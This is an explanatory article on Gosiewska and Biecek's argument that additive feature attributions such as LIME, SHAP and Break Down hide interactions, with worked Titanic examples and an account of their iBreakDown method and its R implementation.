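# Gosiewska and Biecek's critique of additive explanations, and the iBreakDown method

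## Additive attributions and what happens when features interact

A random forest or a neural network can have thousands of parameters, and reading them will not show why the model gave one patient a high risk score and another a low one. Explanation methods try to explain individual predictions after the model has made them. The best-known methods assign each input a number, its share of the prediction. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019), Alicja Gosiewska and Przemysław Biecek argue that these shares can mislead when inputs interact, and they propose a method, iBreakDown, that can report a single contribution for two inputs together. Both were then at Warsaw University of Technology, Gosiewska as a doctoral student. Biecek, who created the DALEX software for explaining models, now directs the university's Centre for Credible AI, according to ELLIIT's *Focus Period halmstad University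 2026*.

### From a prediction to one number per feature

Gosiewska and Biecek consider only tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a feature. The model, f, takes a row and returns a number. Staniak and Biecek (2018), in *Explanations of Model Predictions with live and breakDown Packages*, use a table of Portuguese wines with eleven chemical measurements each and a model that predicts a quality score. For the fifth wine, the model predicts 5.03 (the real score was 5). Someone who asks why wants to know how much the alcohol, the acidity and each of the other measurements contributed to that prediction.

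Attribution methods measure a feature's contribution from a baseline, usually the model's average prediction over a reference dataset, E[f(x)]. The reference dataset is often the model's training data. For a case x\*, the gap to explain is f(x\*) − E[f(x)], and a feature's contribution is the part of that gap the method assigns to it. An additive attribution gives each feature a single number and has no term for features acting jointly. LIME, Break Down and SHAP all produce additive attributions, but they compute them in rather different ways.

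LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, generates many artificial cases in the neighbourhood of x\*, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the cases closest to x\*. Its coefficients are the feature effects, which are not measured from the baseline. Formally, LIME picks the simple model h that minimises L(f, h, π) + Ω(h), where L measures how badly h approximates f near x\*, π measures closeness to x\*, and Ω is a penalty that keeps h simple. For tabular data, LIME first divides each numerical column into bins so that the linear model works with yes-or-no inputs. The coefficients need not add up to the prediction, and Gosiewska and Biecek treat them only as relative importance. How many artificial cases to generate was still an open problem when Staniak and Biecek wrote.

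Break Down, which Staniak and Biecek introduced, starts from the whole reference dataset. The procedure overwrites one column with the value from x\*, in every row, runs the model on the altered table and records the new average prediction. Then it overwrites a second column while the first stays fixed, and so on. After the last column every row is a copy of x\*, so the average has arrived at f(x\*). The contribution of feature i, fixed after a set J of other features, is the shift at its step:

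Δ(i | J) = E[f(x) | J and i fixed at x\*] − E[f(x) | J fixed at x\*]

Each step begins where the previous one ended, so the contributions add up exactly to the gap. A waterfall chart shows them as steps from the baseline to the prediction. When J is empty, the shift is the feature's single-step contribution, Δ(i), which is the change in the average prediction when only that feature is set to its value in x\*.

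The features have to be taken in some order, and the 2018 package chose that order greedily. In one variant, it fixed at each step the remaining feature that moved the average furthest from the baseline. In the other, it worked backwards from the prediction, first releasing the features whose release changed the prediction least. Staniak and Biecek thought this made explanations easier to read, because the features that matter come first.

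SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, avoids choosing one order in which to fix the features. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is its contribution averaged over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among additive attributions, only Shapley values have two properties they wanted: the contributions add up to the prediction, and a feature's contribution does not fall when the model changes to depend on it more. Averaging over every order can take a lot of computation. Ten features have 3,628,800 orders, so software has to take samples or exploit the structure of particular kinds of model.

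### Second-class boys on the Titanic

Biecek and Tomasz Burzykowski show the difficulty using only survival counts for the males aboard the Titanic, in the chapter "Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)" of their 2021 textbook *Explanatory Model Analysis*.

| | Boys (0–16) | Adults (17 and over) | All males |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second class | 11 of 12 (91.7%) | 13 of 166 (7.8%) | 24 of 178 (13.5%) |
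| Other | 22 of 69 (31.9%) | 306 of 1,469 (20.8%) | 328 of 1,538 (21.3%) |
| All | 33 of 81 (40.7%) | 319 of 1,635 (19.5%) | 352 of 1,716 (20.5%) |

Suppose a model uses only class and age group, and its prediction for each male is the survival rate of males who share both. The baseline is 20.5%. The prediction for a boy in second class is 91.7%, which leaves 71.2 percentage points to explain.

Adding class first lowers the rate to 13.5%, the rate among second-class males, so class contributes −7 points. Adding that the passenger is a boy then raises the rate to 91.7%, so age contributes +78.2. If age is added first instead, the rate rises to 40.7%, the rate among boys, so age contributes +20.2. Adding second class then raises it to 91.7%, so class contributes +51. Both orders use the same counts and correct arithmetic, but travelling second class slightly lowers this boy's chances in the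 first and raises them more than his age does in the second.

| | Class | Age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class fixed first | −7.0 | +78.2 | 71.2 |
| Age fixed first | +51.0 | +20.2 | 71.2 |
| Average of the two (Shapley value) | +22.0 | +49.2 | 71.2 |

With two features there are only two orders, so the Shapley values are the averages in the last row. They look reasonable, with second class helping and being a boy helping about twice as much. But the +22 for second class doesn't show that one of the two contributions it averages was negative. It is also wrong as a measure of how much a second-class ticket helped either boys or men. Compared with the average for their age group, boys in second class did 51 points better and adult men in second class did almost 12 points worse.

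The 91.7% is based on only twelve boys, so it doesn't support firm historical conclusions. The sample size doesn't affect the point about explanations, because a model trained on these data could easily learn the same four rates, and an explanation would then have to describe the model as it is.

### The interaction, and where each method puts it

What makes the two accounts disagree is an interaction: the part of the joint effect of two or more features that is not the sum of their separate effects. For a pair of features i and j, Gosiewska and Biecek define it from single-step contributions. Let Δ(ij) be the change in the average prediction when both features, and nothing else, take their values from x\*. The interaction is then

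Δ(ij) − Δ(i) − Δ(j)

For the second-class boy this is 71.2 − (−7) − 20.2, or about 58 points. Put another way, the separate effects would lead one to expect a survival rate of 20.5 − 7 + 20.2 = 33.7%, and the real rate is 58 points above that. (The online text of the chapter has 57, because it copies 91.7 as 90.7 in the subtraction. R4DS's *Intuition and Simplified Example*, a reading group's notes on the book, has 58.)

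The same 58 points appear elsewhere in the table. Class contributes −7 when it comes first and +51 when it comes last, a difference of 58. Age goes from +20.2 to +78.2, again 58. With two features, Break Down assigns the entire interaction to whichever feature comes second. The Shapley value splits it equally, adding 29 points to each feature's first-place contribution, which gives +22 for class and +49.2 for age. This is a defensible way to divide a joint effect if one has to divide it, but readers can't recover the interaction from the two values. A model with no interaction, in which second class always added 22 points and boyhood always added 49.2, would yield the same values for this boy. LIME's linear model has one coefficient per feature and no term for the pair, so it must either absorb the joint effect into the separate coefficients or leave it out.

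Gosiewska and Biecek state that, for any number of features, a Shapley value is the average of a feature's Break Down contributions over all orders. This follows from the usual formula for the Shapley value, which sums Δ(i | S) over every set S of other features, weighted by |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!, where p is the number of features and |S| the size of the set. The weight is the fraction of the p! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, since there are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (p − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. Summing over the sets is therefore the same as averaging over the orders. Break Down contributions depend on the order, and SHAP reports their mean without showing how much they vary from one order to another.

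An additive model has the form f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₚ(xₚ), with one function per feature. Overwriting column i replaces the average of gᵢ with its value at x\* and leaves every other term unchanged, whichever columns are already fixed. Each feature's contribution is therefore the same in every order and equal to its average over orders, and every interaction is zero. In a linear model, the contribution of feature i is its coefficient times the difference between its value in x\* and the column's mean. Staniak and Biecek had already pointed out that Break Down and Shapley values coincide in this case. Whether a model is additive can depend on the scale of its output. A logistic regression adds up effects on the log-odds scale, but the same model expressed in probabilities is generally not additive.

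Break Down, as the two papers implement it, would give slightly different Titanic figures. The 13.5% is the rate among males who actually travelled second class, but Break Down would write "second class" into all 1,716 rows and leave the ages unchanged. With a model that predicts the four group rates exactly, this gives 11.8% instead of 13.5%, and 38.1% instead of 40.7% for boys, and the interaction is about 62 points. The two calculations differ because age and class are slightly correlated in the data, with boys a little more common in second class. The difference is small here but can be large when features are strongly correlated. The proof that order is irrelevant for an additive model holds only for the overwriting version, in which fixing one column cannot change another.

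### How the paper came about

Staniak and Biecek acknowledged this weakness when they introduced Break Down in *The R Journal* in December 2018. They wrote that when one uses additive attributions for a non-additive model, "some information about the model structure will be lost", but that such an attribution may still be useful for many models. They described both Break Down and Shapley values as approximations in the non-additive case.

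Version 0.3 of the breakDown package offered a partial remedy before the article was in print. A September 2018 post on Biecek's blog, SmarterPoland.pl's *Break Down*, announced the release, which has a function that looks for interacting pairs of features and reports one joint effect for the pair instead of two separate effects. The post's example uses a random forest to predict who will be fired in an artificial dataset about employees. For a 58-year-old man, the model predicts a probability of 0.778, compared with an average of 0.386, and the largest contribution, +0.397, comes from age and gender together.

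Gosiewska and Biecek's preprint followed on 27 March 2019, under the title *iBreakDown: Uncertainty of Model Explanations for Non-additive Predictive Models*. The second version, of 29 November 2019, was renamed *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* and added a benchmark on 28 datasets, meant to establish how often additive explanations are likely to mislead. A third version came on 8 May 2020. According to the paper's submission record, the question of how "certain" additive explanations are in the November abstract became how "faithful" they are in the May one. Certainty concerns whether an explanation would come out the same under another order, while faithfulness concerns whether it matches the model. An explanation can be perfectly repeatable without matching the model, as with the Shapley values for the second-class boy.

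The paper seems never to have appeared in a journal or at a conference. As of April 2024, the *Alicja Gosiewska* record in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, listed it only as a preprint, still under its first title. Biecek's list of selected *Publications*, which runs into 2025, includes the 2018 article but not this one, though a selected list is weak evidence by itself. The method did appear in print as a chapter of *Explanatory Model Analysis* (Chapman and Hall/CRC, 2021).

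## Checking an additive explanation for hidden interactions

Gosiewska and Biecek illustrate their critique with another second-class boy, aged two, this time using a trained model. Their random forest predicts survival on the Titanic from age, sex and ticket class. It gives the boy a 0.964 chance of surviving, compared with an average prediction of about 0.41. They explained his prediction with LIME, with SHAP, and with Break Down using two different orders of the variables.

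| | Sex | Class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break Down: sex, class, age | −0.19 | −0.07 | +0.81 |
| Break Down: sex, age, class | −0.19 | +0.48 | +0.27 |
| SHAP | −0.09 | +0.24 | +0.41 |
| LIME | +0.41 | −0.03 | −0.16 |

Gosiewska and Biecek make three criticisms of additive explanations, and they blame interactions for all three. The first is inconsistency, since different methods disagree, even about whether a feature helped or hurt. The second is uncertainty, since a single method can give different answers. For example, Break Down's contribution for class moves from −0.07 to +0.48 when the order of the features changes. The third is infidelity, since one number per feature can't describe a model in which the effect of class depends on age. Infidelity is what a user would most like to detect, but it is hard to see directly. The other two criticisms suggest practical checks, because anyone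 who can run the model can compare methods or change the order.

An additive explanation can look convincing and still hide an interaction. When class is fixed before age, Gosiewska and Biecek read the result as second class lowering the boy's chances by 6.6 points and his youth raising them by 81.2, because most second-class passengers were adults. When age is fixed first, his youth adds 26.6 points and second class adds another 48, because most children were in third class. Someone who saw only one of these explanations would have little reason to suspect the other. Class contributes 54.6 points more in the second order than in the first, and age contributes 54.6 less. That difference is the size of their interaction once sex is fixed, and it is almost the whole gap between the boy's prediction and the average.

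The two orders reveal one interaction but miss others. The contribution of sex looks more stable, at −0.19 in both orders, but both fix sex first. SHAP averages all six orders and gives −0.09. Two of the six begin with sex, so its contribution in the other four must average about −0.04, provided that both methods used the same reference data. Being male apparently lowers the boy's prediction much less once his age or class is fixed.

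### Comparing methods

The most striking disagreement in the table may come from a mislabelled output. In LIME's row, being male greatly raises the boy's chance of survival and being two years old lowers it, the opposite of the actual pattern on the Titanic. Reversing all three LIME signs makes them agree with SHAP's. A survival model has two outputs, "survived" and "died", and LIME explains whichever one the user selects, so the row may show effects on the probability of dying. This is an inference; Gosiewska and Biecek don't discuss it. Their LIME chart uses blue for reasons for death and orange for reasons for survival, so a blue bar for sex would confirm the mislabelling.

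LIME's results on a similar model support the same conclusion. *Code Examples in R*, from the R4DS reading group's notes, uses LIME to explain a different Titanic random forest's prediction for an eight-year-old boy in first class. LIME assigns −0.395 to being male, +0.173 to being 22 or younger, and +0.146 to being in first class. The first two values are close to the paper's figures with their signs reversed.

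The sizes of the LIME, SHAP and Break Down values would also differ even if the model had no interactions. LIME's coefficient for "male" compares males with everyone else, while SHAP and Break Down compare this passenger with the average passenger. Suppose the model is linear, being male lowers the prediction by 0.41, and two-thirds of the reference dataset is male. SHAP's contribution is then only −0.14, because the average prediction already includes two-thirds of the effect. Gosiewska and Biecek write that the three methods would give similar results for additive models, which is slightly too strong, because the signs should usually match but the sizes may differ.

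Correlated features can also make explanations disagree. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces conflicts between explanations to how methods handle interactions and how they handle dependence between features. Its example includes a model term X₃ + 2X₄, where X₃ is −1 or 1 with equal probability and X₄ is normally distributed around X₃. Nothing interacts with X₄. If a method overwrites the X₄ column with 1, as Break Down does, the single-step contribution of X₄ is 2. If a method instead averages over cases that really have X₄ = 1, the contribution is about 2.76, because most of those cases also have X₃ = 1. Both numbers are correct, and the difference between them is not evidence of an interaction.

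A tutorial for the DALEX software tests the methods on artificial data, where the right answer is known. It trains one random forest to predict sign(x₁) + sign(x₂), which is additive, and another to predict sign(x₁)·sign(x₂), which is pure interaction. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and both targets include random noise. The table shows the direction of the inputs' effect on the prediction according to each method. It also gives the R² of LIME's linear model, which is the share of variation in the forest's predictions that the linear model accounts for.

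| Target | Case (x₁, x₂) | LIME | Shapley values | Break Down | LIME's R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (−1, −1) | both down | both down | both down | 0.30 |
| Sum | (−1, 1) | down, up | down, up | down, up | 0.17 |
| Sum | (0, 0) | both up | both down | both down | 0.31 |
| Product | (−1, −1) | both up | both up | up, down | 0.04 |
| Product | (−1, 1) | both down | both down | both down | 0.02 |
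| Product | (0, 0) | both down | both up | both up | 0.003 |

Comparing methods fails in both directions here. For the sum at (0, 0), LIME contradicts the other two although the target has no interaction. For the product at (−1, 1), all three agree although the target is nothing but interaction. The false alarm probably comes from LIME's bins. Zero is exactly where the target jumps, and LIME treats it as one value in a bin that lies mostly to one side. Its linear model predicts 1.86 there, close to the 2 that the target takes when both inputs are positive. (A forest trained on an additive target may also learn some interactions of its own, so the test isn't perfectly clean.)

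The R² column separates the two targets better than the signs do, and in the product's second row it is the only warning. But the additive target's R² is also low, at 0.17 to 0.31, mostly because the binning is coarse. With four equal bins, LIME's input for x₁ = −1 is whether x₁ falls in the lowest quarter, which accounts for only a third of the variation in sign(x₁). Ignoring the extra weight LIME gives to nearby cases, R² for the sum could hardly exceed 0.33, however well LIME worked. For the product it should be near zero, because neither input alone carries any information about the product. A low R² therefore means that LIME's coefficients describe little of what the model does near the case, but it can't show whether an interaction, a curve or the binning is the cause.

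### Changing the order

Reordering gives better evidence, because it keeps the method fixed and changes only the order. Gosiewska and Biecek's procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the model, the case and the reference dataset fixed, and draw K random orders of the features.
2. Run Break Down once in each order.
3. For each feature, take the mean of its K contributions. This estimates its Shapley value.
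4. For each feature, take the interquartile range of the same K contributions, that is, the width of the middle half.

Gosiewska and Biecek call the last quantity, the order spread, "explanation level uncertainty". They plot it as a thick bar and the full range as a thin bar. The spread is zero for an additive model.

Two functions illustrate why the spread is useful alongside the mean. Let f(x) = sign(x₁)·sign(x₂) and g(x) = (sign(x₁) + sign(x₂))/2, with independent inputs that are symmetric about zero. Both functions average 0, and both equal 1 at the point (1, 1). Under g, fixing either input at 1 raises the average by 0.5, whether or not the other is already fixed. Under f, fixing one input at 1 leaves the average at 0, because the other input is still equally likely to be negative or positive. Fixing the second input at 1 then raises the average from 0 to 1.

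| | f: x₁ | f: x₂ | g: x₁ | g: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ fixed first | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₂ fixed first | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The functions f and g have the same Shapley values but behave differently. If x₂ changes from 1 to −1, g falls to 0 and f falls to −1. A user who treated the two contributions of 0.5 as separate effects would predict g correctly and f wrongly. The order spread is 1 for both inputs of f and 0 for both inputs of g.

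*Shapley Sets* (2023) has a similar example, f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with three independent inputs that average zero. All three Shapley values are 1, yet changing x₂ or x₃ affects the output twice as much as changing x₁. Calculating the contributions in different orders reveals the interaction between x₂ and x₃. The contribution of x₁ is 1 in every order, but whichever of x₂ and x₃ comes first gets 0 and the other gets 2.

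In a realistic model, comparing a feature's contributions across different orders helps a user decide which statements to trust. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, another chapter of Biecek and Burzykowski's textbook, uses 25 random orders to explain predictions from a Titanic random forest with seven features. For Johnny D, an eight-year-old in first class, age contributes positively in every order and gender negatively in every order, but fare and class change sign. The Shapley values for fare and class are small and positive (+0.014 and +0.025), and the chapter advises caution because the two features interact. For Henry, a 47-year-old man in first class, the contribution of class runs from +0.12 to +0.23, so it is safe to say that first class raised his prediction. The contribution of his fare runs from −0.03 to +0.07, with a mean of +0.002 and a median of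 −0.009, so a user should not conclude that his fare raised it.

The interquartile range can miss an interaction that the full range shows. For example, suppose a model multiplies five inputs that are each 1 or −1, and all five are 1. A feature contributes 1 when it comes last and 0 otherwise, so it contributes nothing in four-fifths of all orders. Both quartiles are then 0, and so is the interquartile range, although the whole prediction is an interaction. The thin bars are therefore worth checking as well as the thick ones.

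A large spread can also come from the scale of the output. *Model Agnostic Instance Level Variable Attributions* (Biecek, Gosiewska and colleagues, 2023), the manual for the authors' R package, demonstrates the check on a logistic regression and includes a comment that additive models have no explanation level uncertainty. This is true on the log-odds scale, but DALEX explains probabilities by default. Suppose the log-odds start at −4 and each of two features adds 2. The probability rises from 1.8% to 11.9% to 50%, so whichever feature comes first gets 10 percentage points and the other gets 38. Running the check on log-odds removes this spread.

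The check also depends on overwriting columns. In Herbinger and colleagues' example, overwriting gives X₄ a contribution of 2 at X₃ = X₄ = 1 in every order. A version of Break Down that averaged over real cases would give it either 2.76 or 0, depending on the order, even though X₄ enters the model additively.

### Spread and statistical error

This spread measures how much an input's contribution depends on the order, so "uncertainty" is a confusing word for it. For a given model, case and reference dataset, an exact Shapley value is a fixed number. In the sign-product example, listing both orders gives each input a Shapley value of exactly 0.5 and a spread of exactly 1, with nothing left to estimate. Gosiewska and Biecek call each random order a "bootstrap sample" and say that the bars also show the uncertainty of SHAP. But statisticians use the bootstrap to estimate how much a result would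 vary with different data, and here the data stay the same.

Sampling error arises when software draws only some of the orders. As the number of orders grows, the error in the estimated mean shrinks, while the spread of contributions across orders converges to its true value. For the sign product, the standard error of each Shapley value is about 0.16 with ten orders and 0.10 with 25, so two equally important inputs could easily receive estimates of 0.6 and 0.4.

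The R package's function for measuring the spread draws 10 orders by default, and its shap function draws 25, according to the manual by Biecek and colleagues. Ten are too few for a reliable warning. In the sign-product example, there is about an 11% chance that at least eight of the ten orders begin with the same input, which makes the two quartiles coincide and the measured spread zero. With 25 orders, the chance of a zero spread is about 1.5%. Seven features can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so rarer combinations are easy to miss even with 25 orders. A sensible precaution is to raise the number of orders until neither the means nor the ranges change much.

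The 2019 text of the paper also included a check for "model level uncertainty", which refits the model on resampled data and explains the same case again. This tests whether the data were sufficient to determine the model, which is a separate problem from order dependence. A linear regression on thirty rows may give quite different contributions after each refit, even though its order spread is always zero. With the sign product, we know the function exactly, but the order still matters as much as it can. Someone who wants to make claims about passengers, and not only about one fitted model, needs the refitting check too.

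### The defence of SHAP

Gosiewska and Biecek's statement that interactions "are not included in any of these three methods" is too strong for SHAP, which includes interactions in each feature's score but doesn't show them separately. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) recommends Shapley values because scoring a feature on its own ignores interactions. Its example is a sentence that begins "It is not heartwarming", where "heartwarming" is praise by itself but criticism after "not". A Shapley value accounts for this by measuring the word's contribution alongside every possible set of other words.

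*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) lists four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies. The contributions add up to the gap (efficiency). Features that play the same role get equal shares (symmetry). A feature that never changes the model's output gets zero (dummy). When a model is the sum of two others, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions to those two (linearity). Symmetry and efficiency are enough to determine the answer for the sign product, because the inputs play the same role and their shares must add up to 1. The axioms therefore require contributions of 0.5 and 0.5 for f, and the same for g.

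A feature's Shapley value is its own effect, plus half of each interaction it has with one other feature, plus a third of each three-way interaction it is part of, and so on. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) proves this formula. If two employees earn a bonus that neither could have earned alone, splitting it equally is reasonable.

People seldom ask for an explanation in order to divide something up. Biecek and Burzykowski themselves note that cooperative game theory aims to distribute a payoff among players, whereas someone examining a model wants to know how the players affect the payoff. *Shapley Sets* accepts that equal values make sense as a measure of how much each feature contributed to the change in prediction, but objects that they misrepresent what happens when a feature changes. Both points seem right for the Shapley values of f, which divide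 its output fairly but are a poor guide to its behaviour.

This objection is mostly to giving each feature only one number, and Shapley's approach can be kept without that restriction. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, define SHAP interaction values, which form a matrix with each feature's main effect on the diagonal and the pairwise interactions off it. For the sign product, the diagonal entries are zero and the two entries for the pair are 0.5 each, while for g these values are swapped.

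## Computing an explanation that includes interactions

iBreakDown keeps Break Down's sequence of steps but lets two features take a step together. It chooses the sequence from a ranking in which pairs of features compete with single ones. For a case x\*, the procedure that Gosiewska and Biecek propose runs as follows:

1. For each feature i, compute the single-step contribution, Δ(i).
2. For each pair, compute Δ(ij) and subtract the two single-step contributions, which leaves the interaction, I(ij).
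3. Put every Δ(i) and every I(ij) in one list and sort it by absolute size.
4. Go down the list. If all the features in an entry are still free, fix them at x\* and keep them fixed. Otherwise skip the entry. When entry K comes after a set J of fixed features, its bar is Δ(K | J), the shift in the average prediction at that step.

The scores from the first two steps only determine the order. The bars come from the last step and, as in Break Down, add up to the gap between baseline and prediction.

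With p features there are p(p − 1)/2 pairs, so scoring every feature and every pair takes p(p + 1)/2 averages, and the bars take at most p more. Each average requires running the model on the whole reference dataset. Seven features need 28 scores and a hundred need 5,050. Gosiewska and Biecek contrast this with comparing Break Down orders, whose number grows factorially. That comparison slightly overstates iBreakDown's advantage, because an average depends only on which features are fixed. Seven features have 5,040 orders but only 128 possible sets. The R package's default of 25 random orders for Shapley values takes roughly 25p averages, so iBreakDown needs fewer averages up to about fifty features and more beyond that.

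The R software includes interactions only if the user requests them. The manual by Biecek and colleagues lists interactions = FALSE as the default for the break_down function. According to RDocumentation's *predict_parts*, the equivalent function in DALEX also produces an additive Break Down unless the user sets type = "break_down_interactions".

### An eight-year-old in first class

Biecek and Burzykowski work through the procedure in *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, for Johnny D and the seven-feature Titanic forest. He paid a fare of 72, boarded at Southampton and had no family aboard. The baseline is 0.235 and his prediction is 0.422. These are the ten highest of the 28 scores:

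| Feature or pair | Average when fixed | Change from baseline | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| age | 0.505 | +0.270 | +0.270 | gets a bar |
| fare:class | 0.333 | +0.098 | −0.231 | gets a bar |
| class | 0.420 | +0.185 | +0.185 | skipped |
| fare:age | 0.484 | +0.249 | −0.164 | skipped |
| fare | 0.379 | +0.143 | +0.143 | skipped |
| gender | 0.110 | −0.125 | −0.125 | gets a bar |
| age:class | 0.591 | +0.355 | −0.100 | skipped |
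| age:gender | 0.451 | +0.215 | +0.070 | skipped |
| fare:gender | 0.280 | +0.045 | +0.027 | skipped |
| embarked | 0.225 | −0.011 | −0.011 | gets a bar |

Two more single features, sibsp (siblings and spouses aboard) and parch (parents and children aboard), come further down. The next table compares the final bars with those of the additive version, which ranks only the single-step contributions. The additive column can be derived from the chapter's averages, since the two versions differ only in whether they handle class and fare as a pair.

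| | iBreakDown | Additive Break Down |
|---|---|---|
| age = 8 | +0.269 | +0.269 |
| class = 1st | – | +0.086 |
| fare = 72 | – | −0.047 |
| fare:class = 72:1st | +0.039 | – |
| gender = male | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| embarked = Southampton | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| sibsp = 0 | −0.006 | −0.006 |
| parch = 0 | −0.030 | −0.030 |

Fare and class rank second because the ranking uses only their interaction, which is −0.231. Their bar is small and positive because it shows everything the two features do together. Class alone adds 0.185 and fare alone adds 0.143, so with the interaction the pair adds 0.098. The chapter explains that 72 is a high fare for the ship as a whole but below the median for first class, so the combination points to a cheaper first-class ticket. The bar is smaller than 0.098 because the procedure fixes age before the pair. With age at 8, the pair moves the average only from 0.505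 to 0.544.

The same averages show that the interaction between fare and class nearly disappears once age is set to 8, which the chapter does not discuss. The average is 0.505 with age alone, 0.484 when the fare is added, 0.591 when the class is added instead, and 0.544 when both are added. The interaction is then 0.544 − 0.484 − 0.591 + 0.505, or −0.026. The original −0.231 was an average over the ages of everyone in the reference data, most of them adults. iBreakDown ranks everything once, at the start, so it joins fare and class because of an interaction that has almost gone by the time it draws their bar.

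For Johnny D, the effects of class and fare can nearly be separated, although Biecek and Burzykowski write that the "effects of these two variables cannot be disentangled". After age, class contributes +0.086 if it comes before fare and +0.060 if it comes after, while fare contributes −0.021 before class and −0.047 after it. The additive plot would therefore have been more informative here, because it would have shown that first class helped and a fare of 72 hurt somewhat. In *General introduction*, Biecek (2023) ran the additive version for the same passenger on a different random forest and got the same signs, with +0.070 for class and −0.064 for fare.

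A three-way interaction with age, of about +0.21, changed the fare and class interaction. Gosiewska and Biecek note that the method extends to larger groups. Scoring triples would take another 35 averages for seven features. It would not have improved the explanation for Johnny D, because the triple would rank below both age and fare:class, which together already include all its features. Rescoring the remaining features after every step would be a more direct remedy, and would take at most 84 averages for seven features.

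### Which pairs get a bar

When the procedure reaches a single feature that is not yet in a bar, it gives that feature its own bar. A pair can therefore appear only if its interaction is larger in absolute size than the single-step contribution of each of its two features, and if neither feature is already in a higher-ranked pair. Each feature ends up in exactly one bar, so seven features can form at most three pairs.

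This rule leaves out large interactions when one of the features is important by itself. The interaction between Johnny D's fare and age is −0.164, larger in magnitude than the single-step contribution of his gender, but the plot omits it because it ranks below age's +0.270. Any other interaction involving age would also be omitted if its magnitude were below 0.270. Yet users often most want to know about the interactions of features with strong effects.

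The rule also has a sharp threshold, so two nearly identical models can get explanations that seem to describe different kinds of model. Let f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + c·x₁x₂, where the inputs are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1. At (1, 1), each input has a single-step contribution of 1 and the interaction is c. If c = 0.9, iBreakDown draws two bars, +1 and +1.9, without indicating that reversing the order of the inputs would swap the numbers. If c = 1.1, it draws one bar of +3.1.

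A missing pair is therefore weak evidence that two features don't interact. Henry, the 47-year-old in first class, has a joint bar of +0.107 for a different pair, his port and fare (Cherbourg, 25), while class has its own bar of +0.185. Biecek and Burzykowski infer that Henry's lower fare did not modify the effect of class. But because class came first in his ranking, the plot shows only that any interaction between fare and class must be smaller than 0.185, which could still be substantial.

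Users can lower the threshold with the interaction_preference setting. According to the source code in *Model Agnostic Sequential Variable Attributions with Interactions*, the function multiplies every pair's absolute interaction by this number before ranking, and the default is 1. For Johnny D, a value of 2 would move fare:class ahead of age, raising the fare:class bar from +0.039 to +0.098 and lowering the age bar from +0.269 to +0.211. A value of 4 would also join age with gender, and sibsp with parch, although the interaction between sibsp and parch is only −0.004. No value would produce a joint bar for fare:age, because the multiplier raises fare:class by the same factor, so fare is always paired with class first. A high setting therefore produces more joint bars, but not necessarily for the interactions that matter.

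To see a particular pair, a user can specify the order by name. If the order started with fare:age and then class, the pair would get a bar of +0.249 and class would get +0.060. The package names a pair with the later column first, so the order must list "fare:class", not "class:fare". As written, the code skips any name it doesn't recognise, and the bars then don't add up to the prediction.

### Order still matters

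Joining two features removes the choice of which comes first within the pair, but the pair must still be ordered relative to the other features. For example, Gosiewska and Biecek's iBreakDown plot for the two-year-old boy in second class has one bar for age and class together, at +53.5 percentage points, and one for sex. The bars must add up to the gap of 55.6 points, so sex contributes about +2, compared with −19 in both of his additive Break Down plots.

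The sign changes because sex now comes last. Setting everyone's sex to male lowers the average prediction by 19 points, but for a two-year-old in second class, being male makes almost no difference to this model's prediction. If sex had come first, age and class together would have contributed +74.6.

| | Sex | Age and class together | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex first | −19.0 | +74.6 | 55.6 |
| Age and class first (iBreakDown) | +2.1 | +53.5 | 55.6 |

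The joint bar is still an improvement because it includes the 54.6 points that moved between age and class in the additive plots, but another 21 points move between sex and the pair. Gosiewska and Biecek read the plot as evidence that the effect of age depends on class, and it is a better guide to that than either additive plot. But the +2 bar for sex would badly mislead someone checking whether the model treats males differently, so it is worth running iBreakDown again with sex first for that check.

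### Output scale and reference data

The numbers used in the ranking depend on the units of the model's output, so whether a pair of features appears can depend on the choice between probabilities and log-odds. Suppose a logistic regression gives log-odds of −4 for every row in the reference data, and each of two features in the explained case adds 3.

| | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.018 | −4 |
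| One feature fixed | 0.269 | −1 |
| Both features fixed | 0.881 | +2 |
| Single-step contribution of each | +0.251 | +3 |
| Joint contribution | +0.863 | +6 |
| Interaction | +0.361 | 0 |

On the probability scale, the interaction is larger than either single effect, so iBreakDown draws one joint bar of +0.863. On the log-odds scale, it draws two bars of +3. Both plots describe the model correctly. A patient deciding whether to remove one of two risk factors probably cares about the probability, which would fall from 0.88 to 0.27 if either were removed. Someone who wants to know whether the model learned a special rule for the combination should use the log-odds plot, which correctly shows that it didn't.

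In R, the scale can change without the user noticing. When a user passes break_down a bare model, the function calls R's generic predict, which returns log-odds for a logistic regression fitted with glm. A DALEX explainer for the same model returns probabilities. The user can set the scale explicitly with the predict_function argument. For a model with several classes, break_down ranks features separately for each class, so features may be combined in the plot for one class but shown separately in the plot for another.

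The reference data matter for similar reasons. If the reference dataset contained only first-class passengers, setting class to first would change nothing, so class and all its interactions would contribute zero. The explanation would then compare Johnny D's fare with other first-class fares, which may be the better comparison for someone asking why he scored lower than other children in first class. With the full dataset, the procedure also creates some implausible passengers. The single-step contribution of fare includes predictions for third-class passengers who pay 72, so an interaction between fare and class can partly reflect the forest's predictions for passengers on whom there was little or no training data.

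### Noise and readability

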